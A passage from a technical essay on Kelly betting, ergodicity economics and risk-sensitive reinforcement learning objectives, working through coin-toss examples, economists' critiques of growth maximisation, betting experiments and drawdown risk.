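where W_0 is the starting wealth and W_T is the wealth after T rounds. At θ = 1, J_θ is the growth rate of expected wealth. As θ approaches zero, it approaches the expected logarithm of W_T/W_0 divided by T, which is the time-average growth rate in the coin toss. At negative θ, unlucky runs weigh more heavily and the agent becomes more cautious.

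Because W^θ equals exp(θ ln W), J_θ is the exponential utility of the total log return, divided by the number of rounds. An agent that maximises growth is therefore risk-neutral with respect to log returns. For small bets, J_θ is roughly E[X] − ½(1 − θ) Var(X), so θ sets the penalty on variance.

In the coin toss, the best stake satisfies

(1 + 0.5F)/(1 − 0.4F) = 1.25^(1/(1−θ)),

unless this would require staking more than everything. The table shows what a constant stake at each optimum does to a typical run.

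| θ | Best F | Growth rate per round | Median wealth after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5.3% | 1.3 × 10^-21 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 0.25 | +0.62% | 49,800 |
| −1 | 0.125 | +0.47% | 10,500 |
| −3 | 0.062 | +0.27% | 1,500 |

An agent with θ = ½ maximises the expected square root of its wealth. It is more cautious than an agent that maximises expected wealth, but its wealth still doesn't grow in a typical run. The agent stakes everything when θ is about 0.76 or higher. At θ = −1, it stakes about half the Kelly fraction, and its growth rate is a quarter below the maximum.

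Peters and Adamou work with the same family, which economists call isoelastic utility, and derive the dynamics under which each member maximises growth. The fluctuations in wealth must be proportional to x^(1−θ), where x is wealth. For θ = −1, this means they grow with the square of wealth. The transformed wealth is then 1 − 1/x, which cannot exceed 1. If it had a steady upward trend, it would reach that limit in finite time, and actual wealth would become infinite, unless a boundary condition prevented it. No ordinary investment behaves like this, so an investor with θ = −1 is best understood as accepting slower growth in exchange for smaller swings. Whether she should do so is a separate question from what maximises growth.

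### The exponential transformation in the coin toss

According to Baumann and colleagues, the exponential transformation of risk-sensitive learning, h(R) = β exp(βR), maximises growth when returns grow logarithmically in time. Their example is a robot arm that moves quickly towards its target and then slows down for the final adjustments.

This is correct only for a positive β, the risk-seeking case. The slope of h is β² exp(βR), so for the fluctuations in h to be constant, those in the return R must be proportional to exp(−βR). With a positive β, the fluctuations in R shrink as R grows. A steady upward trend in h then makes R grow like (1/β) ln t.

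With a negative β, the fluctuations grow exponentially with the return, and h cannot exceed zero. If h trends upwards, it reaches zero in finite time and the return becomes infinite, whereas if h trends downwards, the return falls logarithmically. This difference is not visible in the published formula, which takes the logarithm of an absolute value. Peters and Adamou's example of exponential utility is also risk-seeking, and it suits wealth that becomes steadier as it grows. The robot arm example therefore supports the risk-seeking transformation rather than the risk-averse one that engineers would use to make a robot safer.

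Baumann and colleagues also trained PPO on the coin toss with the exponential transformation. With a negative β, the agents always learned to bet nothing, and with a positive β, the calculation caused numerical overflow. They attribute the poor results to a mismatch between the exponential transformation and the game, in which wealth itself changes exponentially.

In theory, though, a risk-averse exponential agent should bet. If it stakes a sum s, it gains 0.5s or loses 0.4s, and its expected utility is highest when

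exp(0.9|β|s) = 1.25, or s ≈ 0.248/|β|.

This formula does not include the agent's current wealth, so the best stake is the same sum in every round, as long as the agent can afford it. Discounting the transformed rewards doesn't change that sum.

| β | Best stake | Share of a wealth of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.248 | 0.25% |
| −0.1 | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| −0.01 | 24.8 | 24.8% |

At β = −1, the best stake is too small to distinguish from zero. The agent could also hardly learn it, because h is about −4 × 10^-44 at a wealth of 100, so winning can add almost nothing to the total reward, while losing nearly everything subtracts almost 1. At β = −0.01, the best first stake under the same objective is almost exactly the Kelly fraction. The paper mentions "various choices of β" without listing them, so the zero stakes may reflect the scale of β as much as the exponential form. Training an agent at β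 = −0.01 would settle this.

The exponential objective is still a poor fit for the game, because the stake doesn't grow with wealth. At β = −0.01, an agent with 1,000 should stake 24.8, or only 2.5% of its wealth. Following this strategy gains an agent 1.24 a round on average and typically leaves it with about 1,300 after 1,000 rounds, compared with 49,800 for an agent that stakes the Kelly fraction.

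We can learn little about the risk-seeking objective from the overflow, because it comes from the limits of the number format. At β = 1, double-precision numbers can hold exp(R) only up to a wealth of about 709, and an agent that stakes everything exceeds this after five heads in a row. The starting wealth of 100 is already too large for the single-precision numbers common in neural networks. An agent that did learn this objective would stake everything.

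### Which objectives dynamic programming can optimise

Dynamic programming finds the best action for the last step first and then works backwards. It is the basis of most reinforcement learning algorithms, including those that learn a table of values. It is efficient because the best action depends only on the current state, so the agent can ignore what it has already won or lost.

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) proved that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous objectives dynamic programming can optimise exactly are expected return, exponential utility, and objectives that rank policies in the same way as one of these. Learning the full distribution of returns does not make it possible to optimise any others exactly.

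One reason to use exponential utility is that adding the same past winnings to two options must not reverse their order. Exponential utility meets this requirement because exp(β(c + X)) = exp(βc) exp(βX), so past winnings c multiply every option by the same factor and cancel out of the comparison. The expected logarithm of wealth does not meet it. Suppose an agent can take a certain gain of 10 or an even chance of gaining 30 or losing 5. To maximise expected log wealth, it should take the certain gain if its wealth is 10, but gamble if its wealth is 100.

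The backward calculation for exponential utility resembles the ordinary one. If q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, then

q(s, a) = U_β(r) + (1/β) ln Σ p(s′) exp(β max q(s′, a′)),

where r is the immediate reward, p(s′) is the probability of moving to state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The formula averages exponentials of future values instead of the values themselves.

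Growth is compatible with the theorem because the expected sum of log-return rewards is an ordinary expected return, and the θ family is the exponential utility of the same sum. So in tasks where log returns don't depend on current wealth, such as the coin toss, growth and the other members of the family are the only continuous objectives that an agent can optimise exactly without knowing its wealth.

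For other objectives, the agent needs to see its return so far. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott added this quantity to the state in 2011 in order to optimise CVaR. They used the fact that

CVaR_τ(R) = max over c of { c − (1/τ) E[max(c − R, 0)] }.

For a given threshold c, the agent minimises its expected shortfall below c, and the best action depends on how much more return it needs to reach c. The designer then searches for the best threshold.

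Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) extended this approach in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*. When the state includes the return so far, dynamic programming can maximise the expected value of any function of the return in undiscounted tasks of fixed length. They also built a deep-learning agent on this principle that, once trained, could aim for different specific scores in the video game Pong, depending on the starting value of its running total.

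Their results also imply that, on episodes of fixed length, an agent maximises an expected utility if its rewards are transformed into the changes in some function of its return, such as Baumann and colleagues' h. This holds whatever the reason for choosing that function. The agent should therefore generally observe its current return as well as the usual state. The coin toss is an exception because the logarithm makes current wealth irrelevant.

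If an agent with exponential utility discounts returns by a factor of 0.99 per step, a gamble 100 steps ahead counts for only about 37% of its size, so the agent should be less cautious about it than about the same gamble today. Marthe and colleagues note that the best policy then changes over time, even if the environment does not. For discounted tasks that continue indefinitely, the guarantees from Ávila Pires and colleagues cover neither exponential nor logarithmic functions of the discounted return. Maximising a discounted sum of log returns, however, remains an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

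*Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) presents what it describes as the first table-based learning algorithms that find the best fixed policy for exponential utility with discounting. Earlier work on the discounted problem mostly adjusted a policy by gradient steps, with no guarantee of reaching the best one.

Another approach applies the risk measure at every step, as in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020). This restores the backward calculation but changes the objective. Suppose a player with 100 stakes everything on two tosses of the coin. Her four possible results are 225, 90, 90 and 36, and the worst half of these average 63. If she instead considers only the worst half at each toss, she assumes tails both times, which gives 36. Applying the measure at every step can therefore be much more pessimistic than applying it once to the final result.

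For agents that never stop, *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) proposes measuring the risk of the long-run distribution of per-step rewards, for example its variance or CVaR. With finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, some fixed policy is optimal. A designer could apply such a measure to log returns to penalise volatility beyond its effect on growth. But the measure would be the same whether a market's losses came in long streaks or the same losses were scattered, although streaks make wealth swing far more widely.

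### Protection against a wrong model

An agent that learns in a simulator may meet different odds in use. Exponential utility offers a guarantee against this kind of error. Let P be the model the agent trained on and Q some other model. For a negative β, a standard identity gives

U_β(R) = min over Q of { E_Q[R] + D(Q‖P)/|β| },

where E_Q is the expected value under Q. D(Q‖P) is the relative entropy, which is zero if the two models agree and grows as they diverge. It is as if an opponent could change the odds to hurt the agent but had to pay for every change. A more negative β makes changes cheaper, so the agent prepares for larger errors. Whatever the true model Q is, the expected return is at least U_β(R) − D(Q‖P)/|β|.

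In the coin toss at β = −0.01, a stake of 24.8 has an exponential utility of 0.62 a round. If the coin lands heads only 48% of the time, the relative entropy is 0.0008 and the expected gain is guaranteed to be at least 0.54 a round. The actual expected gain is 0.79.

Baumann and colleagues cite a 1994 paper by Matthew James, John Baras and Robert Elliott as linking robustness to heavy-tailed distributions to robustness to model error, and use this link to justify testing their agents on altered machines. But the guarantee above depends on the exponential, so it does not automatically extend to an agent that maximises growth.

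For the θ family, the same identity applies to log returns. If θ is negative, the growth rate under the true model is at least J_θ − D(Q‖P)/|θ|, where D(Q‖P) is the relative entropy per round. As θ approaches zero, the last term becomes infinite for any error in the model, so an agent that maximises growth has no such guarantee.

In the coin toss, if an agent believes the coin is fair and stakes the Kelly fraction, its fortune shrinks when the true chance of heads is below 47.2%. With the stake for θ = −1, its fortune grows as long as the chance is above 45.8%. The formula guarantees growth down to about 46.1%, which is close to the actual threshold.

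Maximising growth gives a weaker guarantee. If the agent's model P predicts a growth rate g, the logarithm of expected wealth under the true model Q rises by at least g − D(P‖Q) a round, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But this bound applies only to expected wealth, which can rise while almost every run ends in ruin.

The guarantees for negative β and negative θ also become vacuous if something can happen in reality that has zero probability in the training model, because D(Q‖P) is then infinite. A robot trained in a simulator without crashes therefore gets no guarantee about crashes from either one, however cautious its objective.

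## Is maximum growth a better goal or one attitude to risk?

A designer who uses a risk measure has to decide how much risk to accept. Peters and his co-authors argue that maximizing growth requires no such decision, because faster growth leaves any individual richer in the long run, whatever their temperament. Their critics in economics agree with them on nearly all the arithmetic but see growth as one attitude to risk among many. In expected utility theory, the standard economic account, each person assigns a utility u(x) to every level of wealth x and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. Maximizing growth is then the goal of someone whose utility is logarithmic.

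### The case from a single life

Peters and Adamou point out that a decision-maker lives through a single trajectory and has no access to the other imagined worlds that an expected value averages over. They therefore consider the expected value of her wealth irrelevant to her, and the expected value of her utility no more relevant, unless many people really share their results or the averaged quantity is ergodic. In the ergodic case, she will experience the expected value if she waits long enough.

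Proponents of maximizing time-average growth aim to make a person almost certainly richer after enough time. This criterion depends on how her wealth changes, not on utility or her feelings about risk. A worker with wages and no savings faces roughly additive changes in wealth, while an investor faces multiplicative ones. Under this criterion, they should treat the same gamble differently even if they have identical personalities.

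Peters had already read Bernoulli's logarithm this way in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011). On his account, Bernoulli replaced average winnings with a growth rate without noticing. Bernoulli also accepted Cramer's square root, which is not a growth rate for a compounding gamble. Peters objects that people can justify reckless behaviour by abusing this freedom to choose a utility function. Peters and Adamou, whose slogan is "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", also argue from evolution that agents who maximise growth will eventually hold most of the resources.

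### Samuelson's three investments

The economist Paul Samuelson had answered an older form of this argument decades earlier. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971, reprinted 2011) addressed writers who believed that, over a long sequence of bets, maximising growth must come close to maximising expected utility. In his example, as given in teaching slides from Fight Finance, each dollar invested returns 2.70 or 0.30 with equal probability in a risky investment, 1.44 or 0.81 in a milder one, and 1 in cash.

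The average return per dollar is 1.50 for the risky investment and 1.125 for the milder one. The typical growth factors are √(2.70 × 0.30) = 0.90 and √(1.44 × 0.81) = 1.08, so a growth-maximiser who must put everything in one of the three picks the milder investment. If the same coin decides both outcomes, she has a 99% chance of being ahead of the risky investor after 100 rounds. By then, a typical dollar in the milder investment has grown to about $2,200, while one in the risky investment has shrunk to less than a hundredth of a cent. Samuelson accepted that the growth-maximiser almost surely ends ahead, but denied that this makes her choice best for people with other utility functions.

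| Utility of wealth W | Risky | Milder | Cash | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.50 | 1.125 | 1 | Risky |
| √W | 1.095 | 1.05 | 1 | Risky |
| ln W | −0.105 | 0.077 | 0 | Milder |
| −1/W³ | −18.5 | −1.11 | −1 | Cash |

The figures are expected utilities after one round, starting from a dollar. Playing more rounds doesn't make these investors agree. Because the rounds are independent, the expected square root of wealth after T rounds is 1.095^T with the risky investment and 1.05^T with the milder one, so the second investor's preference for the risky investment gets stronger. The last investor's preference for cash also gets stronger.

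The square-root investor illustrates the slogan, because her expected utility rises by 9.5% a round while her actual utility falls by about 5% a round in almost every run. But Peters and Adamou go too far when they write that anyone who maximises expected utility is guaranteed to lose utility over time, unless their utility function happens to be the ergodicity transformation. The investor in the last row holds cash, so her utility never changes, although she ends up poorer than the growth-maximiser.

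The disagreement is therefore about what counts as doing better. The growth criterion compares strategies by the probability that one ends ahead of the other, regardless of the margin. Expected utility also takes the amounts into account, and for the square-root investor, rare fortunes outweigh near-certain losses. Samuelson restated his position in *The backward art of investing money*, arguing that only people with logarithmic utility should maximise the geometric mean.

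Some defenders of growth betting accept this. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, calls the objections theoretically correct but still recommends the strategy for many practical uses. He reports that one of 1,000 simulated Kelly bettors went from a starting wealth of 1,000 to 18 over 700 bets, although every bet had an expected gain of 14%. He also quotes the economist Harry Markowitz, who thought it fair to say that the faster-growing portfolio does better "in the long run", but added that an investor with a finite life and bills to pay need not choose it.

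The long run can also be very long when risks are high, according to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*. In the coin toss, a Kelly bettor needs about 2,400 rounds to have a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who stakes a tenth of their wealth on the same tosses.

### A near-certain fortune

In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reject the premise that an expected value must be something a person can experience. They treat expected utility as a rule for ranking uncertain options, including options that one person faces only once. Its classic justifications don't depend on parallel worlds or on averages over people or time. Deciding under uncertainty involves imagining outcomes that never happen.

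They then describe a choice in which maximizing growth seems to be a terrible strategy. A person has $10,000 and three rounds to play. Process A divides her wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves her with a thousandth of a cent. Process B multiplies her wealth by 10 with probability 0.9999 and otherwise by 10^−200,000, which effectively ruins her. B gives her a 99.97% chance of ending with $10 million.

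Measured in powers of ten, A's growth rate is −3 per round, while B's is 0.9999 × 1 − 0.0001 × 200,000, or about −19. Someone maximising growth should therefore choose A, although almost nobody would choose it.

Peters and Adamou could answer that their criterion applies only after enough time has passed. Here that takes thousands of rounds. B stays ahead of A until its first disaster, and the chance that one has happened reaches one half only after about 6,900 rounds. The example therefore doesn't contradict the long-run theorem, but it shows that the growth rate can be a useless guide to a short game. It also counts against the logarithm as a utility function, since anyone who maximises expected log wealth also chooses A. An economist can pick another utility function, whereas a growth theorist has to say when a game is long enough for the theory to apply.

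### Ford and Kay, and the reply

Ford and Kay describe the new programme as traditional growth optimisation with a "new metaphysical justification" in *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2023). They argue that any general theory of decisions under uncertainty must include psychology, and that the attacks on utility theory are based on a misunderstanding.

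In a *Reply* to the article, Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023) dispute the idea that growth theory works only where no measurable uncertainty remains. They argue that uncertainty is large where the model operates, and that laboratory experiments have borne out the model's predictions, which differ from those of expected utility theory. The eleven signatories include Peters, as well as Baumann, Verbruggen and Ginis, who developed several of the training methods for growth-maximising agents. In their *Rejoinder on Ergodicity Economics*, Ford and Kay respond that Hulme and colleagues misread them and left their criticism unanswered.

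Part of this disagreement may arise because people are looking at different quantities. At the Kelly fraction in the coin toss, the standard deviation of the average growth rate falls from 0.35 percentage points after 1,000 rounds to 0.035 after 100,000, while the standard deviation of log wealth rises from 3.5 to 35. Even after 1,000 rounds, a run one standard deviation above the median has about 34 times the median wealth. The growth rate converges even as the spread in wealth widens, so it doesn't measure the risk that matters to someone who dislikes that spread.

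Ford and Kay also hold that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory, whereas Peters and Adamou prove that the two lead to the same choices when utility equals the ergodicity transformation. Even then, the two can differ over a one-off gift. A gift of 1,000 raises an investor's expected log wealth at every finite date, but its effect on her average growth rate shrinks to zero over time. She therefore prefers the gift if she maximizes expected log wealth at a finite date, but is indifferent to it if she maximizes only her long-run growth rate.

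### The charge of unfalsifiability

Toda (2023) argues in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience* that the theory has produced no falsifiable implications. He considers an investor who divides her money between a safe asset with return r and a risky one with expected return μ and volatility σ. To maximise growth, she should put a share (μ − r)/σ² in the risky asset. Under expected utility with relative risk aversion γ, the share is (μ − r)/(γσ²), so the two shares are equal when γ = 1, which is logarithmic utility.

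Suppose the risky asset returns 8% with a volatility of 20%, and the safe one returns 3%. The growth-maximiser invests 0.05/0.04 = 125% of her wealth in the risky asset, borrowing the extra 25%. An investor with risk aversion γ = 2.5 invests 50%. Toda himself calls the growth formula a testable implication, which weakens the claim in his title. If anything, growth theory is easier to refute than expected utility theory, because it predicts a single number, while expected utility theory can fit many numbers by adjusting γ.

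His other example is a stronger objection. A person lives for three periods, earns an income, and must decide in each period how much to spend and how to invest the rest. Economists have standard methods for this problem, but maximising growth gives no sensible answer. Every dollar spent lowers the growth of wealth, so the best plan would be to spend nothing. Doctor and colleagues similarly object that people care about what they consume along the way, not only about their final wealth.

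### The betting experiments

Peters and Adamou reply to the charge by predicting that if people maximise growth, their apparent utility function should change when the dynamics of their wealth do. Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested this on 18 people over two days. Each day, participants received about $155 and watched how nine images changed their wealth. On one day each image added or removed a fixed sum, and on the other each image multiplied wealth by a fixed factor. Participants then made 312 choices between pairs of fifty-fifty gambles built from those images.

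The researchers estimated a coefficient of risk aversion for each day, on a scale where 0 means linear utility and 1 means logarithmic utility. Growth theory predicts 0 on the additive day and 1 on the multiplicative day. The most likely values were 0.15 and 1.15, and every participant's estimate was higher on the multiplicative day. Choices on the additive day fit the theory less well than the 0.15 estimate suggests. In the 25 choices where linear and logarithmic players would disagree, participants chose the logarithmic player's gamble 72% of the time on the multiplicative day and 49% of the time on the additive day, even though a linear player would mostly have chosen the other gamble.

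Doctor and colleagues, who saw an early version, objected that the analysis treated each choice as if the participant received its outcome immediately. But the experimenters hid the outcomes, drew ten of them at random at the end of the day and capped the payout. Multiplicative outcomes are also harder to calculate, and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds.

In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026), who include Peters, redesigned the experiment to address such criticisms. They registered their analysis in advance, displayed each participant's wealth throughout, applied every outcome immediately and paid in proportion to final wealth. The group estimate of risk aversion was 0.10 under additive dynamics and 1.06 under multiplicative dynamics, and all 58 participants were more risk-averse under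 multiplicative dynamics. Personal differences remained, since people who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (a correlation of 0.44). But according to Skjold and colleagues, respondents in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2022) became more risk-averse under multiplicative dynamics only when they were under time pressure.

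These results are strong evidence against a model in which each person applies one fixed utility function to current wealth at every choice. Skjold and colleagues acknowledge that this is a specific interpretation of expected utility theory. Someone with a fixed logarithmic utility for her final payout could also behave differently in the two games. Suppose she has 1,000 points in the additive game and expects to gain another 8,000 before it ends. Losing 400 now would reduce her expected final wealth by less than 5%, so she would act as if her risk aversion were about 1,000/9,000 = 0.11. In the multiplicative game, it would be 1 throughout.

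The two explanations predict different behaviour later in the additive game. As the rounds run out, a player who cares about her final payout should grow more cautious, while a growth-maximiser should not change. Skjold and colleagues found the difference between the games in both halves of the session, which somewhat favours the growth explanation. Choices in the last few additive rounds would better distinguish the two.

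Even if people do bet as growth-maximisers, it doesn't follow that a designer should make an artificial agent do the same. A critic such as Samuelson could accept that people bet this way without changing his mind about what maximises expected utility.

### Changing the reward or changing the objective

In their tutorial, Baumann and colleagues criticise expected value as an objective, but the log-return agent that did best in their coin-toss example was also maximising an expected value. In their earlier paper, they explicitly present the transformation as an alternative to changing the objective, so that researchers don't have to invent new algorithms.

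An economist could therefore argue that the problem lies in the choice of reward, not in maximising its expected value. When the reward is raw profit, a large enough profit in one run makes up for any number of ruined runs. A designer who doesn't accept that trade-off has specified the wrong reward.

The two diagnoses are mathematically equivalent. Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth W ranks policies in the same order as maximising exp(E[ln W]), the geometric mean of wealth. The first takes the ordinary average of a new reward, ln W, while the second takes the geometric average of the original reward, W. *Should we Maximize the Geometric Expectation?*, an essay on ethical decision-making, recommends thinking of the geometric expectation as a different way of averaging, but an agent would behave the same way whichever description its designer had in mind.

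Peters's side has a good practical reply, which is that the designer can use the dynamics to choose the reward. Expected utility theory permits any increasing function of wealth, so the choice is a matter of taste. With the growth calculation, the designer can derive the function from facts about the task before training starts. The calculation can also show that the logarithm is a bad choice. For example, suppose an agent with a wealth of 100 can repeatedly win 50 or lose 40 with equal probability, always in fixed amounts, and can go into debt along the way. If it judges each round by the expected log return, it refuses to play until its wealth exceeds 200, so it never starts. With the linear reward suggested by the additive dynamics, it would play and earn about 5 a round.

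The calculation still assumes that the designer cares about a single run over a very long time, which the dynamics can't establish. A fund that will pay out next year, or an owner who would give up some growth for smaller swings, has a reason to choose another member of the θ family, in which growth is just one case, θ = 0. Sheng and Baumann leave a similar choice to the designer, since the way wealth evolves doesn't determine their weight λ.

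The dynamics of wealth determine how to measure its growth, and when wealth compounds, raw profit is not a valid measure. Whether the designer wants to maximize growth depends on the time horizon and on who receives the money.

### When agents share their winnings

Sharing is the case in which both sides agree that the average across agents matters. Suppose several agents stake everything on separate coin tosses, then pool their wealth and divide it equally before the next round. Two agents with equal wealth get two heads a quarter of the time, which multiplies their joint wealth by 1.5. A quarter of the time they get two tails, which multiplies it by 0.6. The other half of the time they get one of each, for a factor of 1.05. Their growth rate is

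¼ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 1.05 + ¼ ln 0.6 ≈ −0.002.

The table extends this to larger groups and adds the stake that would make each group's wealth grow fastest, if nobody can borrow.

| Agents sharing | Growth per round at full stake | Best stake | Growth per round at best stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5.3% | 0.25 | +0.6% |
| 2 | −0.2% | 0.49 | +1.2% |
| 3 | +1.6% | 0.73 | +1.8% |
| 5 | +2.9% | 1 | +2.9% |
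| 10 | +3.9% | 1 | +3.9% |
| No limit | +4.9% | 1 | +4.9% |

(As before, these are changes in the natural logarithm.)

Three reckless agents that share their wealth grow more than twice as fast as one careful agent betting the Kelly fraction. With five or more agents, staking everything maximises both the group's growth and its expected wealth, so the two objectives lead to the same policy in this game. An operator who runs many trading programs and can move capital between them every day therefore has good reason to care about the ensemble average.

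The agents have to share after every round. If three of them each stake everything for 1,000 rounds and share only at the end, they will almost certainly have next to nothing to divide.

The agents' luck also has to be independent. If one coin decides every agent's bet, sharing changes nothing, and any number of agents shrink at 5.3% a round. Even if that happens in only half of the rounds, chosen at random, an unlimited pool shrinks at 0.2% a round, exactly like two independent agents. *Decision Theory and Stochastic Growth*, by Robson, Samuelson and Steiner, makes the same distinction in general terms. It connects growth under risks that strike individuals separately with maximising utility, and growth under risks that strike everyone at once with choosing a growth-optimal portfolio. A fleet of identical trading agents in one market is closer to the second case, however many of them there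 are.

Maximizing expected return can benefit an operator even when most of its customers lose money. For example, a company might sell a full-stake betting agent to 1,000 customers, each betting on a separate coin, and charge a fee proportional to their combined wealth. After 20 rounds, the expected combined wealth is 2.65 times its starting value, and with that many customers the actual figure will probably be fairly close. Yet about three quarters of the customers will have lost money, and the typical customer will have lost about two thirds of their starting wealth.

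## How much protection against ruin does maximum growth give?

An agent can be ruined in two ways. Its losses can compound until almost nothing is left, as happens to coin-toss players who stake too much, or a single event can end the run permanently, as when a robot is destroyed. Maximising growth prevents the first kind of ruin if the agent knows the odds, although the agent's wealth will still sometimes fall a long way. It handles irreversible events much less well, because it can rank a one-in-a-million risk of total loss no better than a 1% risk.

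### How far wealth can fall

Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, gives a formula for the probability that a bettor's wealth ever falls to a given level, assuming that wealth moves in very small steps. If a bet has an average gain of m and a volatility of s per unit of time, the Kelly fraction is m/s². If the bettor stakes c times this fraction, log wealth has drift g = (m²/s²)(c − ½c²) and variance v = c²m²/s².

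A Brownian motion with positive drift g and variance v ever falls by a distance d with probability exp(−2gd/v). Falling to a share x of the starting wealth means falling by d = ln(1/x) on the logarithmic scale, so the probability is x^(2g/v). The edge and the volatility cancel out of 2g/v, which leaves

P(wealth ever falls to a share x) = x^(2/c − 1), for c below 2.

| Stake as a multiple of Kelly, c | Growth, share of maximum | Chance of ever halving | Chance of ever falling to a tenth | Chance of doubling before halving |
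|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 44% | 0.8% | 1 in 10 million | 99% |
| ½ | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 89% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 10% | 67% |
| 1½ | 75% | 79% | 46% | 56% |
| 2 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

At the full Kelly fraction, the chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth is one in two however good the bet is, because a better bet leads to a larger stake. Half Kelly cuts this chance to one in eight and gives up a quarter of the growth. The coin toss has larger steps than the formula assumes, but the result is similar. A player who stakes F = 0.25 has between a 45% and a 50% chance of ever falling to half her starting wealth.

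Someone who plays forever is certain to lose half her peak wealth again and again, because the chance of halving is the same from every new peak. In the coin toss at the Kelly fraction, the first such fall comes after fewer than 100 rounds on average.

However, a large fall from a peak isn't necessarily dangerous. *On Kelly Betting* (2017) criticises the Kelly fraction as too aggressive, using an even-money bet that wins 99% of the time. The Kelly fraction is 98%, so one loss takes 98% of the bettor's wealth, and the chance of at least one loss in 252 bets is 92%. But each win nearly doubles her wealth, so six wins make up for a loss. She has about a 5% chance of falling to half her starting wealth, because that happens only if she loses very early.

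The simulation in which Ziemba found a Kelly bettor who lost 98% also included bettors who staked half as much. Of 1,000 full-Kelly runs, 84 ended with less than half the starting wealth, compared with 10 at half Kelly. The median full-Kelly bettor multiplied her wealth by 17, and the median half-Kelly bettor by 8. Thorp reports that most of the gamblers and investors he knew strongly preferred half Kelly or close to it.

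*Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling* (2016) calls such fractions ad hoc and proposes that the bettor instead set a limit on the probability that wealth ever drops below a chosen level, then maximise growth within that limit. In its example, the chance of ever losing more than 30% must stay below 10%. By Thorp's formula, 0.7^(2/c − 1) = 0.1, so c is about 0.27. In the coin toss, the stake is then about 0.067, which gives a little under half the maximum growth rate.

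A player can also limit losses by setting aside a reserve and betting only with the rest. Suppose she starts a coin-toss game with 100, sets aside 70, and always stakes a quarter of whatever she has above 70. Her first stake is 7.5, and her wealth can never fall below 70. Her median wealth after 1,000 rounds is about 15,000, compared with 49,800 for a player who stakes a quarter of everything. A player who always stakes 0.067 of her wealth has a median of only 1,800 and still has up to a 10% chance of falling below 70. The reserve doesn't change the long-run growth rate, because 70 becomes a negligible part of a growing fortune, so two policies can have the same growth rate even though only one of them guarantees a minimum.

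### Overestimating the edge

All these figures assume that the bettor knows her odds. In the small-step model, a stake f gives a growth rate of mf − ½s²f², which is highest at the Kelly fraction and falls back to zero at twice that fraction. If a bettor believes her edge is twice its true size and stakes the full Kelly fraction for that edge, her wealth stops growing, and a larger error ruins her. If she instead stakes half of what she thinks is the Kelly fraction, she stakes the true Kelly fraction when she overestimates her edge twofold.

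Errors of this size are easy to make. Suppose a coin-toss agent has to estimate a fair coin's chance of heads from 100 practice tosses. If 56 come up heads, it calculates a Kelly fraction of 0.52, above the 0.5 where growth turns negative. At least 56 heads come up about 14% of the time. An agent that stakes half the Kelly fraction it calculates makes the same mistake only if at least 67 tosses come up heads, which happens less than once in 2,000 times.

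Investors face a harder version of this problem. In the earlier example, the risky asset beats the safe one by 5 points a year with a volatility of 20%, so the investor should put 125% of her wealth into it. If she estimates the 5 points from 25 years of returns, her standard error is 4 points. She has about an 11% chance of estimating at least double the true advantage, in which case she borrows heavily and her wealth grows no faster than the safe asset.

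Ziemba and MacLean's *Using the Kelly Criterion for Investing* cites earlier work by Vijay Chopra and Ziemba on which estimation errors cost an investor most. For investors with logarithmic utility, errors in average returns matter about 100 times as much as errors in covariances, and errors in variances matter about 3 times as much. For more typical investors, the figures are about 20 and 2. A growth-maximiser therefore relies unusually heavily on estimating the average return accurately, which is also hard to do.

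The errors also tend to be overestimates of the edge, which lead to bets that are too large. Thorp points out that investors pick strategies because their past results look good, and some of those results are luck. Strategies that do work attract competitors, who reduce the profit. He recommends staking between half and all of the estimated Kelly fraction. *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025) gives the same range for the same reason. At two thirds of the Kelly fraction, a bettor keeps about 89% of the maximum growth.

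Some practitioners invest much less than the Kelly fraction. Ziemba describes an investment by the fund manager Mohnish Pabrai that had an 80% chance of at least doubling, a 19% chance of breaking even and a 1% chance of losing everything. The Kelly fraction was 97.5% of his wealth, but he invested 10%. Ziemba suggests possible reasons, including that the probabilities may have been wrong and that Pabrai had other investments available.

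The model can also be wrong about how prices move. Thorp calculates that, if prices moved without jumps, an investor in Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway would have maximised growth by holding shares worth 6.2 times her own wealth. He advises against that much leverage because prices can jump, as they did when the US stock market fell 23% in a single day in October 1987. An equal fall in Berkshire shares would have cost her 143% of her wealth.

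Ziemba and MacLean simulated investors who borrowed to buy shares and adjusted their holdings only once a year. In the worst of 3,000 runs, even an investor at 78% of the calculated Kelly fraction ended in debt. They had used a formula that assumes continuous trading, so the calculated fraction was too high for investors whose losses can build up for a whole year before they react. Borrowing can therefore make gradual losses irreversible.

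### How long the long run is

The guarantee that the Kelly bettor will end up ahead says nothing about when. If she stakes the full Kelly fraction and her rival stakes half of it on the same bets, the number of rounds she needs to be k standard deviations ahead is about

16k²s²/m².

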